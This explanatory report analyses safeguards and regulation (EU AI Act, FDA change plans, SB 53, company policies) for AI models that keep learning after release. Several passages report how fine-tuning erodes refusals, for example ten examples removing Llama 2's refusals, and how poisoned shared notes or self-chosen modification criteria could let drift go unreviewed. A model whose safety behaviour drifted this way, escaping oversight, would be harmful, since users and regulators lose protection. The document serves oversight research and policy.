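A developer who saves the weights at intervals can return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. If only an adapter is being trained, each saved version takes little storage. Nobody has to understand how the weights changed in order to replace them. But someone has to notice the problem, and rolling back also erases everything else the model learned after that version was saved.

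Subtracting only the bad update doesn't work in general, because later updates depend on earlier ones. In the one-weight model from the section on update methods, the first observation adds 0.50 to w and the second adds 0.38. Subtracting the first update leaves 0.38, but updating on the second observation alone would have given 0.50.

The cleaner repair is to restore the version from before the bad update and repeat the later training without that update. If the model learns a harmful behaviour on day 40 and the developer discovers it on day 100, the developer must repeat about 60 days of updates. This requires a log of the training data, which may include users' private messages. Some of the later data will also come from conversations with the affected model, so training on its answers could teach the harmful behaviour again.

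### Text memory or weight updates

A text memory simplifies several of these safeguards. Deleting a note requires no retraining, but it leaves in place any other notes the model wrote under that note's influence, so a good system would record which earlier notes each new one drew on.

At HunterJay's rate of ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens per task, one assistant writes around 7,500 words of notes a day, which a person could read in half an hour. For a million assistants, other models would have to do most of the reading.

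Notes are also easier to steal or spread than weight updates, because any capable model can read a text file, while an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Developers can limit the spread of harmful notes by controlling who may write to shared memory and by reviewing new notes before other users' assistants can read them.

A product could learn style and vocabulary through weight updates, as in Saka's experiments, while storing its rules about whom to trust and what to refuse as text. The weight updates could still change what the model refuses. Khattar and colleagues' models became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on ordinary instructions, so weight updates would still need their own safety tests.

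### One session, one user or everyone

Models that update within a session need safeguards that add almost no computation per step, because full checks after every update would be too slow. Resets, frozen layers and a cap on the number and size of updates all meet this requirement. Developers can test a sample of sessions before release and use the results to choose the caps.

Developers can justify much more work on safeguards when learning is shared across users, because each update affects everyone and needs checking only once. Screening, replay, safety tests against the original model, repeated character training and saved versions all suit this case. Resetting the model after each session would erase what it had learned, so developers can roll back to a saved version instead.

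Weights that persist for a single user are the hardest to protect. They accumulate changes as a shared model's weights do, but the developer would have to test every user's copy separately. For these products, readable notes are the better default. If a developer does update each user's weights, a small adapter trained with replay and given a fixed expiry date would at least limit how long an unnoticed change could last.

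## What existing rules require of systems that keep learning

An expiry date on an adapter would be voluntary. Legal requirements depend mostly on what the product is for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it, but this is only partly true of the Act. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and other articles deal with systems that continue to learn. Those other articles cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

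A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. A general coding assistant normally meets neither condition. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

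### When a change makes a new system

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A "substantial modification" after release requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. An unplanned update that does neither is not substantial, even if it changes the model's weights greatly.

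CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies this to a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. If the retailer starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, with attendance records and a video feature that nobody assessed, that is probably a substantial modification. Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because it is routine but may change how well the software performs for different demographic groups.

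Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn is not substantial if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The amending law that the EU published in July replaced a different paragraph of the article, so this exemption remains. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description doesn't mention weights, so a system that learns through a notes file might also qualify.

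No provider can list in advance the weights that a year of use will produce. The exemption refers to changes in the system "and its performance", which suggests that the provider must specify a range of results as well as a learning method. CERRE similarly reads it as covering learning only while it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, the hiring software's provider might commit to keeping accuracy above 90% and selection rates for men and women within three percentage points of each other.

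For most of the listed purposes, however, providers assess their own systems. CERRE points out that they can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and that a broad enough definition could cover almost any later change. The EU's new machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, are stricter. They require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, according to the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

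### Systems that learn from their own outputs

If a high-risk system continues to learn, the Commission's *Article 15* requires its developers to reduce feedback loops as far as possible, which it describes as biased outputs that influence the system's later inputs. For example, if a retailer's hiring software rarely recommends graduates of one college, the retailer will hire few of them. The next round of training data will contain few successful employees from that college, and the software may rank its graduates even lower.

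The article sets no numerical limit and specifies no test. It is unclear whether "biased" covers every harmful feedback loop, such as when an agent trains on its own failures and keeps repeating them. Another paragraph requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which matters more when any user of a product can supply its training data.

The Act relies on monitoring to catch whatever these measures miss. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu cites systems that continue to learn as a reason for providers to monitor their products after release and report serious incidents. But the Act defines serious incidents as harms such as deaths, property damage and breaches of fundamental rights. If a model gradually stopped refusing harmful requests, the change would not be reportable until it contributed to one of those harms.

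### General-purpose models

The models behind most assistants fall under separate rules, which already apply. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*). Its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

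Few adapters will come close to the threshold. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each new token takes about as much computation as an old one, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. A customer whose adapter learned from 10 million tokens a day would need almost 1,400 years to reach it. A company that trained on 10 billion tokens a day would need 500 days, assuming regulators added the updates together. Compute is also a poor guide to whether a model is still safe, since ten examples were enough to remove the refusals from Llama 2 7B.

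The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined a more direct approach, which is to compare the answers or capability profiles of the original and modified models. It has also considered indirect measures based on how the model was altered. Comparing answers would catch a small update with large effects, provided the questions covered the behaviour that changed.

The guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, so daily updates don't create a new legal model every day. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, sets out when they must reassess the most powerful models. Signatories must update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. The code's examples of possible causes include further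 post-training and access to new tools. Signatories must also generally update the report every six months for their most capable models.

If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. This works well for planned versions. When a model learns automatically, however, the code does not specify whether the deliberate change is each update or only the developer's original decision to turn learning on.

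### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for approving changes in advance. A device maker normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that, with such a plan, the FDA authorises specified changes as part of the original application. The maker can later introduce those changes without applying again.

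In a predetermined change control plan, the maker should describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the final guidance added a section on version control.

For example, the maker of software that checks photographs of moles for cancer might plan to retrain it for new phone cameras. The plan would specify how the maker collects and labels new photographs, set the test in advance, and require the retrained software to detect at least 95% of melanomas. If a version detected only 93%, the maker could not release it under the plan.

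Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* links predetermined change control plans to software's "continued learning", which could mean either occasional retraining or constant change. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. But it recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can verify and validate. A device that learned from every patient would have to pass its validation tests automatically before using each new set of weights. The plans therefore allow continuous learning in principle, but they suit scheduled updates much better. The guidance only makes recommendations, and it doesn't show that the FDA has authorised a device that learns continuously.

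### State laws and company policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

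Leaving the definition to developers lets them adapt it to new training methods, but it also lets them choose one that their own updates never meet. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under that version, which Anthropic has since revised, a model that learned nothing dangerous but gradually stopped refusing requests could have gone six months without a full assessment.

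OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning, if they mean that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Switching on learning during use would probably qualify. The framework is less clear about the many updates that would follow.

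### Three kinds of update under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to an adapter discarded after each session, an adapter kept for one customer, and daily updates shared by all users. The EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's plans are relevant only to products within their scope.

| Rules | Discarded after one session | Kept for one customer | Shared daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Exempt if planned and within the assessed limits | Exempt on the same terms, but a new purpose requires a new assessment | Exempt if planned and within the assessed limits |
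| EU code of practice | Unclear whether each session's learning is a deliberate change | Unclear for the same reason | New assessment before release if the update undermines the case for acceptable risk |
| FDA change plans | Possible if the plan includes automatic changes and their validation | Possible if the plan includes changes for individual sites | Possible if every update passes the planned tests |
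| California's SB 53 | No definition, but probably not a new version | No definition | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

The EU's definition of a substantial modification sets no minimum duration for a change. In principle, an adapter that breaks the assessed limits for ten minutes counts as one, even if the system then discards it. An inspector would have trouble proving this unless the provider had kept the adapter or a log.

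The hardest question about an adapter kept for one customer is who made the change. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule is easy to apply if the company runs the fine-tuning itself. But if the vendor's software automatically trains on the company's documents, the vendor supplies the method and the company supplies the data, and the Act does not clearly assign the result to either. The July amendments require the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk use.

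With shared daily updates, as with SafeAnchor's refusal checks, the measured change depends heavily on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. The EU's high-risk rules handle this well because the limits are set in the initial assessment and don't change with each update. SB 53 refers only to a modified version of "an existing frontier model", so a developer could compare each day's model with the previous day's and never find a substantial difference.

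### Approving the way a system learns

The EU exemption and the FDA's plans already partly shift approval from a particular version to a learning procedure. Regulators have a strong practical reason to go further. AESIA reports that conformity assessments of medical devices in Spain have taken about 6 to 12 months on average and now take up to 18. No regulator could repeat such an assessment for a model that changes every day, let alone for each of Chan's 720,000 updates. Approving the procedure would also reward developers for choosing learning methods with predictable effects, and tests in simulated use could provide some of the evidence.

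The main objection to approving an update procedure is that its results also depend on the data. Bakman and colleagues' fragile Llama model stayed safe after one gradient step on school mathematics but became unsafe after one on everyday instructions. An approval would therefore have to cover the kind of data as well as the update rule, and a general assistant's users could give it almost any kind. Medical devices are easier to approve because they do a narrow job that experts can agree on how to test. Nobody has an equivalent test for everything a general assistant should and should not do.

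A narrow system can cause problems in other systems even when it stays within its plan. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where software estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and other programs use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the risk software recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the other programs may perform worse although nobody has changed them. An assistant that passes its answers to other AI agents could cause the same problem.

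The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation when it exceeds those limits. It also suggests that test reports state how long they remain valid and that regulators be able to see a model's behaviour in real time. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The most defensible approval would combine them with approval of the learning procedure. It would cover a learning method, a kind of data, limits on how far behaviour may depart from the tested version, and an end date. For hiring software or a mole checker, a regulator could write most of those limits now. For a general assistant, the regulator could begin with refusals of the most dangerous requests, for which developers already have tests, but would have to leave much of the assistant's other behaviour outside the approval.
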